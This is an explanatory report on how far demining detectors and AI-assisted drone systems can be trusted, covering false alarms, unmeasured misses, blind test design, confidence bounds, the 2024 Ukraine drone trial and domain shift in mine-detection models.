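# How far autonomous systems can be trusted to find and dispose of hazards

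## What is handed over, and why are the errors hard to see?

Mine clearance, or demining, means finding and disposing of explosive ordnance so that people can use the land again. Explosive ordnance includes mines, bombs, shells, submunitions (the bomblets that a cluster weapon scatters) and improvised devices that can still explode. Some of it is unexploded ordnance (UXO), which means munitions that were fired or dropped but failed to go off. People with metal detectors and hand tools still do most of the searching, but machines now do some of the work. Software searches drone photographs for mines, radar helps distinguish mines from scrap, and armoured vehicles thrash the soil with chains to set off any explosives in it. Many of these machines are operated by remote control, whereas an autonomous machine chooses its own actions.

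Screening airport baggage, reading mammograms and looking for flaws in software are similar searches. In each, the searcher looks for something rare and harmful among many harmless things, and can raise a false alarm or miss the real thing. Checking a false alarm exposes it, but a missed hazard, such as a mine, may stay unknown until it kills someone.

### From suspicion to released land

The whole process is formally called land release. *Land Release* (2009, amended 2019), the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) standard for national programmes, defines it as applying "all reasonable effort" to find and remove all presence and suspicion of explosive ordnance. Each country's mine action authority decides what counts as reasonable effort.

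Work usually starts with a non-technical survey, in which surveyors collect military records, accident reports and the memories of villagers and former soldiers without entering the dangerous ground. Indirect evidence, such as good farmland that nobody farms, can make a place a "suspected" hazardous area, while direct evidence, such as a mine sign or a crater, makes it a "confirmed" one. In a technical survey, teams go in with detectors, dogs or machines to find the boundaries of the contamination. Clearance means removing or destroying all the ordnance in a defined area, down to a depth the authority has specified.

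Land can leave the list after any of these steps. UNMAS calls it cancelled after non-technical survey, reduced after technical survey and cleared after clearance. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), operators in Cambodia cancelled 15.43 square kilometres, reduced 34.48 and cleared 80.44 in 2024. About 12% of the released land therefore came off the list on non-technical survey alone. This can be reasonable, since thin evidence often leads surveyors to draw suspected areas too wide. But operators do not search cancelled land with detectors, so any mine there would go undetected.

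In *Land Release Research Agenda*, a review for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), Rabie and Basto (2026) divide the practical work into detection, location, excavation and disposal. The standard tool for detection is the hand-held metal detector, which senses metal as a proxy for explosive. Location means drawing the boundary of the contaminated area. In excavation, a deminer digs down to the source of each signal to identify it, unless a visual check, a brush or a magnet has already done so. Disposal is mostly by demolition. Teams blow up items on the spot if they are unsafe to move and generally take the rest to a demolition site. The explosions scatter new metal fragments, which detectors will pick up the next time the ground is searched.

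### Four decisions

In this sequence, people flag objects as suspicious, dismiss others as harmless, destroy objects, and declare areas safe. A programme can hand all or part of any of these four tasks to a machine, and the risks differ a good deal between them.

Pointing out possible hazards is the easiest task to hand over to software. If the software marks a rusty tin in a drone photograph as a mine, a deminer loses some time walking over to check it. Rabie and Basto describe this kind of automated recognition as fast and cheap, but limited because cameras show only what lies on the surface.

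Whether software only points out objects or also dismisses the rest of the field depends on what people do with its output. The two can look like a single decision, because software that marks fifty objects in a photograph leaves everything else unmarked. If deminers search the whole field anyway, the software has only pointed. But if they check only the fifty marks, it has dismissed the rest of the field, even if nobody intended that.

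There is still a strong case for handing over dismissal, for safety as well as financial reasons. Deminers dig up millions of signals by hand every year. Rabie and Basto report that most of the deaths operators entered in the sector's accident database for 1977 to 2024 happened during this digging. It brings deminers closer to the explosive than any other task, at distances where protective equipment works less well. A tool that could reliably identify which signals to leave in the ground would save deminers' lives. The question is how many people who use the land afterwards would be killed by explosives it had wrongly dismissed.

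Destroying an object by machine keeps people away from the blast, but the machine can fail. Flails (the vehicles with chains) can throw a mine aside instead of setting it off, according to Evans, Temple and Nelson's *The Detection Problem*, a 2024 history of eighty years of mine detection.

Declaring an area safe differs from the other three because it applies to ground rather than objects. It covers every spot where no instrument gave a signal and every spot the surveyors left outside the boundary. Rabie and Basto list as an open question which quality checks would make remote sensor output credible evidence for such a decision. National standards govern who may make the decision and who is accountable for it.

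### Counting the false alarms

A target is an object that the searcher has to find and remove, including the inert objects that testers plant. Clutter is any other harmless thing that a sensor picks up. A false alarm is a harmless object, or an empty spot, that the searcher reports as a hazard. A miss is a hazard that the searcher does not report. The probability of detection is the share of targets that the system reports under stated conditions. Ground truth is verified knowledge of what was at each location. Evans and colleagues insist that, for buried objects, a deminer can get it only by digging, because a sensor can suggest what a signal is but cannot confirm it.

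Whether a mine left in the ground counts as a miss depends on how deep it is, because land is cleared only to a specified depth. In Cambodia that depth was 13 cm at the time of the trials described below, and one detector there found a mine at 29 cm. If that mine had been left in the ground, the land could still have counted as cleared.

Rabie and Basto report that metal detectors give up to 100 false alarms for each real item, or more in cluttered or mineral-rich soil. Dual-sensor detectors, which add ground-penetrating radar to the metal detector, can reduce this to about 40 to 1 on coarse, dry soils that conduct electricity poorly. In worse soils the range is 100 to 1,000 false alarms for each mine. The review takes these figures from older papers on particular sensors and soils, so they are better treated as orders of magnitude than as the current performance of any one device.

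Field counts give a firmer idea. The HALO Trust, a demining charity, tried two dual-sensor detectors in live minefields. *The HALO Trust and HSTAMIDS* (Boshoff and Cresci, 2008) covers a detector that L-3 CyTerra had built for the US military. *Using MINEHOUND in Cambodia and Afghanistan* (Daniels, Braunstein and Nevard, 2014) covers a commercial detector, the MINEHOUND. All five writers had an interest in the results, because they worked for HALO, for the American programme that sponsored the trials, or for the firms that made the MINEHOUND, but the counts of metal signals are simple records.

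| Trial | Metal signals | Items found | Signals per item | Signals per square metre | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSTAMIDS, Cambodia, 2006–08 | 1,423,902 | 5,610 | 254 | 2.4 | Boshoff and Cresci |
| MINEHOUND, Cambodia, 2010–13 | 661,890 | 845 | 783 | 1.2 | Daniels and colleagues |
| MINEHOUND, Afghanistan, 2012–13 | 197,044 | 6 | 32,841 | 0.5 | Daniels and colleagues |

The Afghan ground had the least metal per square metre but by far the worst false alarm ratio, because it had hardly any mines. In the 1980s the Mujahideen had laid low-metal anti-tank mines thinly across the plains of Herat province, and the teams cleared 432,082 square metres to find six of them. The ratio therefore depends on the ground as much as on the detector, and it will rise when a programme moves from a dense minefield to a sparse one, even if the detector works exactly as before. Sparse minefields are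 common. In Cambodia in 2024, teams destroyed about 7,600 anti-personnel mines during clearance and survey (excluding call-outs to single items), fewer than one for each hectare cleared.

Radar considerably reduces the number of metal signals that deminers have to investigate. Evans and colleagues report that HSTAMIDS picked up 33,437,336 metal signals in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo from 2006 to 2021, and that the radar rejected about 95% of them. Of the 1,816,199 left to investigate, 56,907 were mines, so deminers dug about 32 times for each mine. Without the radar, they would have dug nearly 590 times for each one. (The stated rejection rate is 95.04%, but the counts give 94.6%.)

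### Why nobody counts the misses

All these numbers come from digging. When deminers dig up a cartridge case, they count it as a false alarm. An object that the operator has passed as harmless would normally stay in the ground, so nobody learns whether it was a mine. Evans and colleagues give no count of mines among the 31.6 million signals that the radar rejected. Boshoff and Cresci report the share of clutter rejected each year (86.3% in 2006, 96.5% in 2008) and the number of mines found, but not the number of mines present, which is needed to calculate a probability of detection.

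HALO could catch some misses by also digging up the objects that operators had dismissed. At the start of the HSTAMIDS trial, teams cleared all the searched ground a second time by the conventional method. They marked each signal with a numbered chip and recorded the operator's verdict separately so that it could not influence the diggers. Within a week, some operators were rejecting close to 100% of the clutter. HALO's managers took this as a warning. The mines in that field gave a strong radar tone, and the operators might have been listening for it instead of following the rule to treat any signal with both a metal and a radar response as a probable mine. An operator with that habit would have had few false alarms but would have walked past a mine with a fainter return. The managers began slipping inert copies of a mine with very little metal into the lanes, and the operators became a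 bit more cautious.

Later HALO dropped the second clearance and had operators put a red chip on probable mines and a blue one on clutter, with instructions to treat both as dangerous. After digging at thousands of blue chips without finding a mine, the deminers naturally began to dig harder, and HALO gave them a hoe with a two-metre handle so that they could work quickly from a distance. Then the teams moved to Prey Chan, near the Thai border, where a square metre could hold up to 25 metal signals. The constant tones tired the operators' hearing, and one of them marked an anti-personnel mine as clutter. The deminers found it because they were still digging up the signals marked as clutter. Had HALO left those signals in the ground, the mine would have stayed there and the trial would have recorded one fewer error. HALO then set a limit on clutter density and rotated operators daily in the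 worst areas.

The MINEHOUND teams worked in a similar way. A deminer swept a strip of ground with an ordinary metal detector and laid a red disc on every signal. The MINEHOUND operator then passed the radar over each disc from two angles, left it in place if there was any radar sound, and swapped it for a blue one if there was none. Deminers excavated the red discs by hand. In Cambodia they tore out the blue ones with an adapted brush cutter, which took seconds instead of minutes. Daniels and colleagues report that no signal marked as clutter there turned out to be a landmine. This claim carries more weight than a manufacturer's assurance because it covers roughly 609,000 blue discs, and crews went on to excavate them. Since people dug in either case, the radar result only affected how carefully they did it.

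Digging up every signal checks only the places where there was a signal. At Ou Tameng, a low-lying Cambodian minefield that floods in the wet season, an HSTAMIDS operator got a clear radar return with no metal tone. It was a mine whose metal parts had corroded after years under water. HALO's staff tried various metal detectors on it and none responded. A conventional team could have dug up every scrap of metal around that spot, logged each false alarm correctly, and still left the mine behind with no entry in the log. The second clearance at the start of the trial had the same weakness, because a method can supply ground truth only for the objects it can find.

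When nobody digs, missed mines are discovered through accidents. Evans and colleagues cite a demining organisation's claim that several accidents in Herat in 2015 involved mines that detection dogs had missed. They also quote American figures from Vietnam for three months of 1968, when troops identified 40.9% of booby traps by eye, 3.9% with metal detectors and 51.3% by setting them off. These percentages leave out any traps that nobody identified. On released land, where years may pass before anyone steps on a given spot, the count of missed mines will lag much further behind the true number.

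The gap also affects systems that learn from data. According to Rabie and Basto, the promise of AI-assisted sensor fusion depends on verified data from real operations. Evans and colleagues want a library of signatures from harmless objects as well as mines. Both kinds of record come from digging. Once people stop digging up what a model has dismissed, new ground truth comes only from its alarms, and the mines it misses never enter the training data as errors.

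### A site with ten mines

A spot check can do little about this, as a simple example shows. Suppose a site holds 10 mines and 10,000 pieces of clutter, and the detector finds 95% of the mines and flags 20% of the clutter. It will raise about 2,010 alarms, of which 2,000 will be for clutter and, on average, 9.5 will be for mines, or roughly one alarm in 211. Deminers will dig for weeks and complain, with reason, about the false alarms, and everyone will know the false alarm rate precisely.

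The detector passed some 8,000 other objects as harmless. Across many such sites, it would miss about one mine for every two sites.

Suppose a manager picks 500 of the passed objects at random and has them dug up. On average the team will find 0.03 of a mine, so about 97% of the time it will find nothing. A clean result is weak evidence that the detector works. A detector that found only half the mines would leave five behind, and the same check would still come up clean about 72% of the time. If the detector found no mines, all ten would remain, and the check would come up clean slightly more than half the time. If a single mine is left among the 8,000 objects, the team has to dig up 4,000 for an even chance of finding it, which is half the work the detector was supposed to save.

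The example is also generous, since about one object in a thousand in it is a mine, compared with one signal in nearly 33,000 in Herat. If the radar had dismissed one mine among the roughly 195,000 signals it rejected there, a random check of 500 would have had about one chance in 390 of finding it. Random digging on this scale cannot establish a detection rate, so testers need targets whose number and positions they already know.

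## How do you test a detector when misses are rare and buried?

Testers can count misses if they plant the hazards themselves. In a blind test, they bury inert targets, record where each one lies, and send in operators who do not know the positions. Any target an operator fails to find is a known miss.

A workshop of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) drafted a test protocol for hand-held metal detectors, *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003). It is a workshop agreement and, according to its cover page, should not be treated as an official standard. The GICHD (2009) describes such agreements as supporting the UN's mine action standards by covering test methods that those standards leave out. The protocol's present status is unclear, because Estonia's standards catalogue lists it as withdrawn from March 2016 while the British catalogue lists it as current. It is still worth examining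 in detail because testers have tried it out. *Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance* (Gaal, 2007) analyses four trials based on it, which Germany's federal materials-testing institute ran in Germany and Croatia in 2003 and 2005.

### From burial to score

The testers first choose a site with the same soil as the local minefields, preferably the "noisiest" in the area, the soil whose magnetic response disturbs a detector most. They mark out lanes 1.5 to 2 metres wide, cut the vegetation and remove every piece of metal they can find. They leave magnetic stones in place, because a signal from a stone counts as a false alarm.

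They then bury at least 28 targets in each type of soil. These could be seven copies each of four kinds of mine at one depth, or seven copies of a single kind at each of four depths. The targets can be disarmed mines, replicas, or standard capsules that hold a known piece of metal. One of the capsules that is hardest to detect contains only a steel ball 3.2 mm across. The targets lie flat, in random order, at least half a metre apart so that the detector cannot respond to two at once. The testers survey each target's position, show the record only to the people running the test, and rake the surface. If the test lasts for days, they inspect the lanes daily for hollows and other clues that rain or settling soil may have produced.

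At least three operators, and preferably six, take part. They practise on separate ground and then search the lanes without the other operators watching. Each operator sets the detector to the highest sensitivity the soil allows and puts a non-metallic marker wherever the centre of a target seems to be. The testers measure where the markers are and pick them up. On the next pass, the operator searches in the opposite direction, which makes it harder to remember where the signals were. Every operator searches with each detector at least twice.

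To match markers to targets, the testers draw an imaginary circle, the detection halo, around each target. Its radius is 10 cm more than half the width of the target's metal parts, so a mine whose metal parts are 4 cm wide gets a halo with a 12 cm radius. A marker inside a halo counts as a find, and a marker outside every halo counts as a false alarm. A halo with no marker in it counts as a miss.

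The larger the halo, the more targets an operator can "find" by chance. An operator who ignored the detector and scattered two markers per square metre at random would still find about 6% of the targets with a halo of 10 cm, and about 43% with one of 30 cm. A detection rate therefore means little unless the false alarms are reported with it.

After the last pass, the testers dig up the targets to check their recorded positions. They also investigate any spot that keeps producing false alarms. If they find a stray piece of metal there, they drop the markers around it from the results. Gaal reports that this happened in practice, because clearing a lane with metal detectors never removed all the metal. The more sensitive detectors were penalized for picking up the remaining fragments, since those detections counted as false alarms.

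The protocol also has to rotate the detectors among operators and lanes. If one operator used only one detector, nobody could tell whether good results came from the detector or the operator. With four operators, four detectors and four lanes, testing every combination would take 64 runs. Gaal used a design called a Graeco-Latin square to cut this to 16, with each operator using each detector once and each detector tested once in each lane. A design this small cannot show whether a particular operator is unusually bad with a particular detector, so later trials tested more of the combinations.

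In the basic test, any metal counts as a correct detection. This is reasonable for a metal detector, but the test cannot show whether a dual-sensor detector, or software that sorts signals, can tell a mine from a tin lid. CEN mentions a clutter test only as an optional extra for local programmes. For drones and other remote sensors, Rabie and Basto report that there is no commonly accepted protocol, which makes it hard for national authorities to approve them.

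### Building and reading a ROC curve

Many systems give each object a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to set the threshold above which an object counts as a hazard. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the system performs at every possible threshold. Suppose a test site holds 10 targets and 40 pieces of clutter, and the software scores all 50 objects between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented.

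| Threshold | Targets flagged (of 10) | Clutter flagged (of 40) | Probability of detection | Share of clutter flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 26 | 100% | 65% |

Each row gives one point on the curve. Its height is the probability of detection, and its distance to the right is the share of clutter flagged. A good system's curve climbs steeply near the left-hand edge, because it finds most targets before it raises many false alarms. A system that scored objects at random would flag equal shares of targets and clutter, so its curve would run along the diagonal. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds the last target but adds 16 useless digs.

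Testers can draw the curve only if they know what all 50 objects are. Suppose they dig up only the 12 objects that score above 0.7. They find eight targets and four pieces of clutter, but they cannot tell whether the system found eight targets out of eight or eight out of ten. They also cannot plot a point for any lower threshold, because they have not dug up the objects that score between that threshold and 0.7.

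In American trials on land, crews therefore dug up every detected object, whether or not a system had classified it as ordnance, according to Cazares and Bartel's *Receiver-Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves to Assess Advanced Detection and Classification Technology*. This still left out anything that no system detected, but Cazares and Bartel think at least one system probably found each munition, since several systems, sometimes with several teams each, covered the same site. That assumption is fair for steel shells but weaker for mines with hardly any metal, which detectors working on the same principle could all miss.

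Scorers can draw the curve only after the test, when they know the ground truth, and by then anyone can pick the threshold that worked best. In the American trials, the developers had to commit to a threshold before they saw the ground truth, and the scorers marked it on the curve as a separate dot. That dot matters most because a team in the field also has to choose its threshold without knowing the answers.

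An ordinary metal detector gives only one point for each sensitivity setting, since the operator either puts down a marker or does not. The plot's horizontal axis is also different. Nobody can count the places where a detector could have sounded and did not, so Gaal plots false alarms per square metre, as the statistician Katherine Simonson had proposed in 1998. Simonson's *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* also gives methods for deciding how much area testers must search to measure that rate. Each point is uncertain both horizontally and vertically, but Kerekes (2008) found that very few publications deal with both.

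### How many targets are enough?

If a detector finds each target with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* targets in a test with probability *p*ⁿ. A detector with a true detection rate of 80% would find all 27 targets in a test only about once in 400 tries, so finding all 27 is good reason to reject 80% as the true rate. A detector with a 90% rate would find them all about 6% of the time, which is too often to rule out 90%.

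By convention, testers draw the line at 5%. The lowest detection rate they cannot rule out is the one for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a detector finds all 27 targets in a test, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 89.5%. If it finds all 70 in a larger test, the bound is 95.8%. Over many tests, a bound calculated this way will be higher than the true detection rate at most 1 time in 20. When a detector finds all *n* targets, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

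If the detector misses one of the *n* targets, the bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of at most one miss, *p*ⁿ + *n**p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*), equals 0.05.

| Targets | Lower bound if all are found | Lower bound after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 60.6% |
| 27 | 89.5% | 83.6% |
| 70 | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| 299 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 748 | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Showing 99% takes 299 targets without a miss. With one miss allowed, it takes 473. (Gaal and Cazares and Bartel use two-sided intervals, which are a little stricter at the lower end. With all targets found, they give 87.2% for 27 targets and 94.9% for 70.)

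A very good detector can easily fail such a test. One that finds 99.5% of targets would miss at least one of the 299 in 78% of tests, and one that finds 99.9% would do so in about a quarter of them. A programme that allows no misses will therefore reject many detectors that meet its requirement. To avoid this, it would have to bury more targets and allow a few misses.

The 99.6% figure in the table comes from the early days of UN mine clearance standards. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, refers to a 99.6% clearance standard that the UN and its agencies had adopted and were already redrafting. He saw "little intellectual foundation" for a replacement and asked how anyone could measure the quality that deminers actually achieved. Mansfield (2001), in *The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS)*, dates the first edition of the UN's clearance standards to March 1997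 and the start of their review to October 1999. UNMAS now defines land release in terms of "all reasonable effort". The old figure applied to clearance as a whole, and a single pass with a detector is only part of that, but it would have been hard to verify. Testing it under one set of conditions would have taken about 750 planted targets without a miss.

Most tests are much smaller. Seven identical targets at one depth, the protocol's minimum for each combination, give a lower bound of 65% on the detection rate if an operator finds all seven in one pass. Testers can raise this bound by having more operators search the same lane, but repeat passes add less evidence about other mines than new targets would. Six operators who each search a lane of 28 targets twice have 336 chances to detect a target. Detecting one every time would give a bound of 99.1% if there were 336 separate targets, but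 the 28 targets share any peculiarities in how the testers made and buried them. Gaal counts every chance separately, which is reasonable for comparing detectors on the same lanes. For a claim about untested mines, the bound should be closer to the 89.9% that 28 targets support.

The bound also assumes that testers report every test. A detector that finds only 90% of targets has about a 5% chance of finding every target in a test with 28 of them. Over ten such tests, it has about a 42% chance of doing so at least once. A manufacturer could then publish only that test and claim a bound of nearly 90%, even if the detector had missed targets in the other nine.

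### Which mines does the result cover?

The calculation treats the planted targets as a random sample of the hazards the detector will meet in the field. They never are, so the bound covers only targets like those in the lanes, in similar ground.

A detector's miss rate depends heavily on how deep the mines are buried. In a 2005 Croatian trial, testers estimated the depth at which each of four detectors would find the PMA-2, a mine with very little metal, about half the time. The estimates ranged from 7.4 to 10 cm, while UN guidance at the time set the clearance depth at 13 cm. All four detectors might have found every PMA-2 at 3 cm, and a large enough test at that depth could have put a low upper bound on their miss rates, even though they would probably have missed most of the mines at 13 cm.

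Soil can change the result just as much. Iron-rich soils produce a magnetic response, and detectors lose some sensitivity to metal when operators adjust them to ignore it. CEN warns that a detector may respond differently to soil that the testers have dug up and moved. It adds that a single reading of magnetic strength can misrank two soils by how much they interfere with a detector, because detectors react to how the soil's response changes with frequency. A second part of the protocol, CEN's *Humanitarian mine action* (2008), gives field teams simple procedures for recognising soils that cause trouble for metal detectors and radar. Moisture also affects detection, especially by radar, which works less well in wet clay.

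Newly planted targets are also in better condition than real mines. Metal parts corrode over years in the ground, as they had in the mine at Ou Tameng that no metal detector could find. A test with new replicas gives no evidence about old mines, so CEN suggests that testers imitate corrosion by altering or removing a replica's metal part. The basic test also leaves out long vegetation, rough ground and tilted mines. Each condition that a programme wants to cover needs its own targets. Five types of mine at three depths in two soils make 30 combinations, and showing 99% detection for each would take nearly 9,000 targets in total.

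Tests can also understate how well detectors perform. Most mines lie close to the surface, but all the detectors find shallow targets, so testers have to bury many targets near the limit of what the detectors can find to tell them apart. Gaal recommends depths at which the detection rate falls between about 50% and 100%. The overall detection rate in such a trial will be lower than the same detectors would achieve in most minefields, and is mainly useful for ranking them.

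Operators may also do worse in a test. They know that nothing will explode, they often work under time pressure, and they may have had only a day or two to learn several detectors. In the first two of the trials that Gaal analysed, each operator made about eight runs a day. By the last trial, the limit was two. Detection rates rose, the differences between detectors became clearer, and the professional deminers in that trial no longer differed significantly from one another. The organisers had changed several things at once, including the training and the order in which operators switched detectors, so the lighter workload may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the same kind of detector can get quite different scores depending on how testers train and schedule the operators.

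One proposed remedy was to let deminers believe that a test lane was part of a real minefield. Gaal thought this hardly achievable, because realistic depths would require a huge number of targets and local deminers often know where the minefields are. Deminers who discovered the deception might also wonder whether the next real minefield was another test. He "very strongly believes" that no test can establish how many mines deminers miss in the field, and he would sooner rely on accident investigations, though they are rough. He seems to be right about the field miss rate, but a blind test can still disqualify a detector that misses shallow targets in easy soil, even if the test lanes don't represent real minefields.

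### When ground truth is scarce

Seabed tests show how much of this depends on cheap digging. Cazares and Bartel work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helps design and score trials for the US Department of Defense. In late 2020, a boat towed a sonar system over nine inert munitions and six clutter objects planted for a trial in Sequim Bay, Washington State. The system correctly identified seven of the munitions and raised two false alarms.

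The system found seven of nine targets, or 78%, which Cazares and Bartel call "imperfect but promising". With so few targets, the one-sided 95% lower bound is only 45%, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from 40% to 97%. Even if the system had found all nine, the lower bound would have been 72%. Planting more objects is difficult because permits limit where the objects can go and how long they can stay, and divers can spend only a limited time under water.

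The positions are also uncertain, because satellite navigation does not work through deep water and the instruments that replace it can be at least ten times less precise. On land, scorers usually set the halo at 20 to 30 cm, about the width of a shovel. Under water, they need a much larger halo, so a stray alarm is more likely to count as a find. They also have to keep munitions at least two halo radii apart, so the test cannot show how the system performs when munitions lie close together.

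Currents or a ship's anchor may move the targets. If a shell rolls away between the survey of its position and the sonar run, the scorers will record a miss where the shell used to be and perhaps a false alarm where it is now. Surveying before and after the run shows that a target moved, but not when, so the scorers have to drop it from an already tiny sample. Tracking devices inside the targets would solve this, but they fit more easily into a 105 mm shell than a 37 mm one. Testers can also reduce movement by choosing a calm season and working quickly. Cazares and Bartel accept that this biases the result but argue that it does little harm, since clean-up teams can usually wait for calm water too. Their argument is reasonable as long as the teams do wait.

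Sending divers to dig up everything the sonar detects would cost too much, so the scorers have to assume that the only munitions present are the ones they planted. That assumption is defensible at a site with no history of military use. At a former firing range, however, they would count an alarm on a real, unrecorded shell as a false alarm, and a real shell that the system missed would not appear in the results.

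The number of harmless objects is even less certain, because the seabed is full of rocks, anchors and rubbish. It can be estimated by counting everything the system detected and subtracting the planted munitions, but this rewards a system for detecting more rubbish. Suppose two systems both detect all nine munitions and end up with 10 false alarms. If one initially detected 200 other objects and the other 50, their false alarm rates are 5% and 20%, although divers would have the same amount of work to do. Cazares and Bartel therefore prefer to compare systems by the number of false alarms, or the number per unit of area.

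The sonar missed two munitions, both 81 mm projectiles, the smallest in the test. If the testers had planted only larger shells, the system might well have scored 100%, and with more small ones it might have scored much lower than 78%.

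## How well does AI find mines from the air?

Drones can photograph a suspected minefield without anyone setting foot in it. *Drones and Tech Revolutionizing Landmine Clearance* (2025), a news item from the Center for International Stabilization and Recovery, reports that the HALO Trust flew drones for more than 85,800 minutes in Ukraine in 2024 and identified over 11,000 hazards, including mines, rockets and grenades. That is about eight hazards per hour of flight, and someone has to find them in a great many photographs. HALO would like software to do most of this work. Its head of research and development, Matt Abercrombie, says in the HALO Trust's *Pioneering innovative technology* that AI recognises mines in drone imagery in a fraction of the time a human operator would take. That speed is easy to believe, but it is much harder to establish how many mines the software misses.

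### From photograph to map

The drone flies back and forth over the area and photographs it in overlapping strips. It has to stay low if the mines are small. Binghamton University (2026) gives a flying height of 10 to 20 metres for finding the PFM-1, or butterfly mine, a plastic mine about the size of a mobile phone that armies scatter from the air.

An object-detection model then examines the photographs and draws a box around anything that resembles a mine. Many teams use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of models that process a whole picture in one pass and can run on a laptop in the field. The model gives each box a score, and the software discards those below a threshold. A person checks the rest, and the software converts their positions in the photographs into map coordinates.

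Mapping the mines adds further error. Many teams first stitch the photographs into one large image, which takes a lot of computing. The Binghamton researchers instead calculated each position from the drone's location and camera angle. Their mean error was about 1.75 metres, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, a summary of their paper. That is accurate enough to locate a cluster of mines, but a deminer would have to search a circle of that radius, which covers nearly 10 square metres.

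In a statement on ReliefWeb, the charity HALO describes labelling thousands of images by hand to train the model and having trained staff vet its false positives and negatives. To find the false negatives, staff have to search the photographs in which the model drew no box, and even then they can find only the mines that are visible.

### Why cameras do not see buried mines

An ordinary camera records light reflected from the surface, so even a thin layer of soil hides a mine completely. More training cannot help software recognise an object that left no trace in the picture. A camera may pick up freshly turned earth or dead plants above a mine, but these signs fade as the ground settles.

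Thermal cameras record the heat the ground gives off. A mine warms and cools at a different rate from the soil around it, so it may stand out at one time of day and disappear at another. A mine buried just below the surface can slightly change the temperature of the soil above it, but the effect depends on depth, moisture and sunshine. *PFM-1 landmine detection in vegetation using thermal imaging* (2025) describes thermal imaging as promising only under certain conditions, even for mines on the surface, and notes that there is too little labelled thermal imagery for models to generalise well.

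A hyperspectral camera splits light into hundreds of narrow bands instead of the usual three colours. Software can compare the light from each pixel with the known signature of a mine's casing, which helps when the mine is the same colour as the grass. But the camera still records only light from the surface.

Magnetometers detect buried iron and steel by measuring how they distort the Earth's magnetic field, while metal detectors induce currents in any buried metal and pick up the response. Neither picks up much signal from a plastic mine. Ground-penetrating radar can detect one because plastic and soil reflect radio waves differently, but it works less well from a drone than from the ground.

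*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared nine kinds of sensor on one field of planted mines and munitions. Ordinary colour photographs had the highest detection rate for surface items, 94.8%. However, only 45.4% of the targets were distinctive enough to identify uniquely, so many of the others could presumably be mistaken for something harmless. Hand-held metal detection and magnetometry found more than 95% of the buried items that contained iron or steel, but less than 10% of the plastic ones. Radar on a cart found 55.6% of the buried plastic items, and radar on a drone found 18.2%.

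A survey can combine sensors, but most of them fail to detect a buried plastic mine. Such mines are among the most important targets, since demining teams have spent decades looking for low-metal mines such as those in Herat.

### The 2024 trial in Ukraine

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) tested seven teams in central Ukraine in May 2024. Crowther and Shepel describe the two test fields in *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems*. The smaller field covered 1.44 hectares and held 27 items, to imitate a confirmed hazardous area. The larger covered 5.75 hectares and held only six, to imitate a suspected one. The organisers used real mines and munitions without their explosive, buried some and left others on the surface, and recorded their positions by satellite. Each team had two days. All seven surveyed the smaller field, but faulty equipment, wind or wartime flight bans kept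 four from surveying the larger one.

The best two teams each found more than 55% of the items across both fields. Crowther and Shepel give the results for the smaller field as percentages. That field had 27 items, more of them on the surface than buried, and the percentages fit only if 14 were metal and 13 plastic, with 18 on the surface and 9 buried.

| Team | Sensors | Metal (of 14) | Plastic (of 13) | Surface (of 18) | Buried (of 9) | Total (of 27) |
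|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Camera and magnetometer | 10 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Four | Camera only | 8 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

(Team seven's surface count and team four's buried count follow by subtraction.)

The two totals are practically the same, but the teams found different things. The magnetometer helped with buried metal, and the team that relied on cameras did better on the surface. Surprisingly, that team also seems to have found two buried items, perhaps because some items were only half buried. Another possible reason is that the test range's rules required the organisers to plant everything the day before testing began, so disturbed earth or dead plants probably revealed some of the buried items. Crowther and Shepel acknowledge this flaw and recommend leaving items in the ground for at least a week before testing, and preferably a month or more.

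They also report that the range was full of scrap metal, which interfered with calculating false alarm rates. They publish no such rates, so there is no way to know how many false alarms each team raised while finding its 16 or 17 items.

Crowther and Shepel conclude that combinations of these sensors can "reliably identify" items that are metal or lie on the surface, which is generous given the results. The highest score in any category was 78%, for surface items, by team seven, which missed four of 18 objects lying in the open or under vegetation. With so few items, its true detection rate could be as low as about 45%, using the confidence bound from the previous section. Together, the seven teams found every surface item and 60% of the buried ones, but a programme that hired all seven would also have to check all their false alarms. No team could reliably detect buried plastic items.

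The larger field covered 5.75 hectares and held a single PFM-1, a small plastic mine. One team found it with the help of AI object recognition, which is encouraging, but one mine is too few to establish a detection rate.

### When the ground changes

The Ukrainian trial is more than two years old, and there are better detection models now. Researchers have since examined domain shift, a problem that could affect any of them. Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. A model trained on photographs of gravel in summer may do badly on wet leaves in autumn, even if the mines are identical.

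In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of nine families of detection models on photographs from Italy, then tested them on two further sets, one from Italy and one from the United States. The photographs show harmless stand-ins for two types of mine, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2. Because a ground robot took the photographs, the results are better evidence of how changes in terrain affect detection than of how well the models would perform at a drone's flying height.

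All 35 versions did worse on the American photographs. The table shows results for a few of the versions. "Mines found" is the probability of detection (called recall in machine learning), and "correct boxes" is the share of the model's boxes that marked a mine (called precision).

| Model | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US | Correct boxes, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 45.9% |
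| RT-DETR-XLarge | 70.2% | 18.4% | 54.0% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 97.8% |
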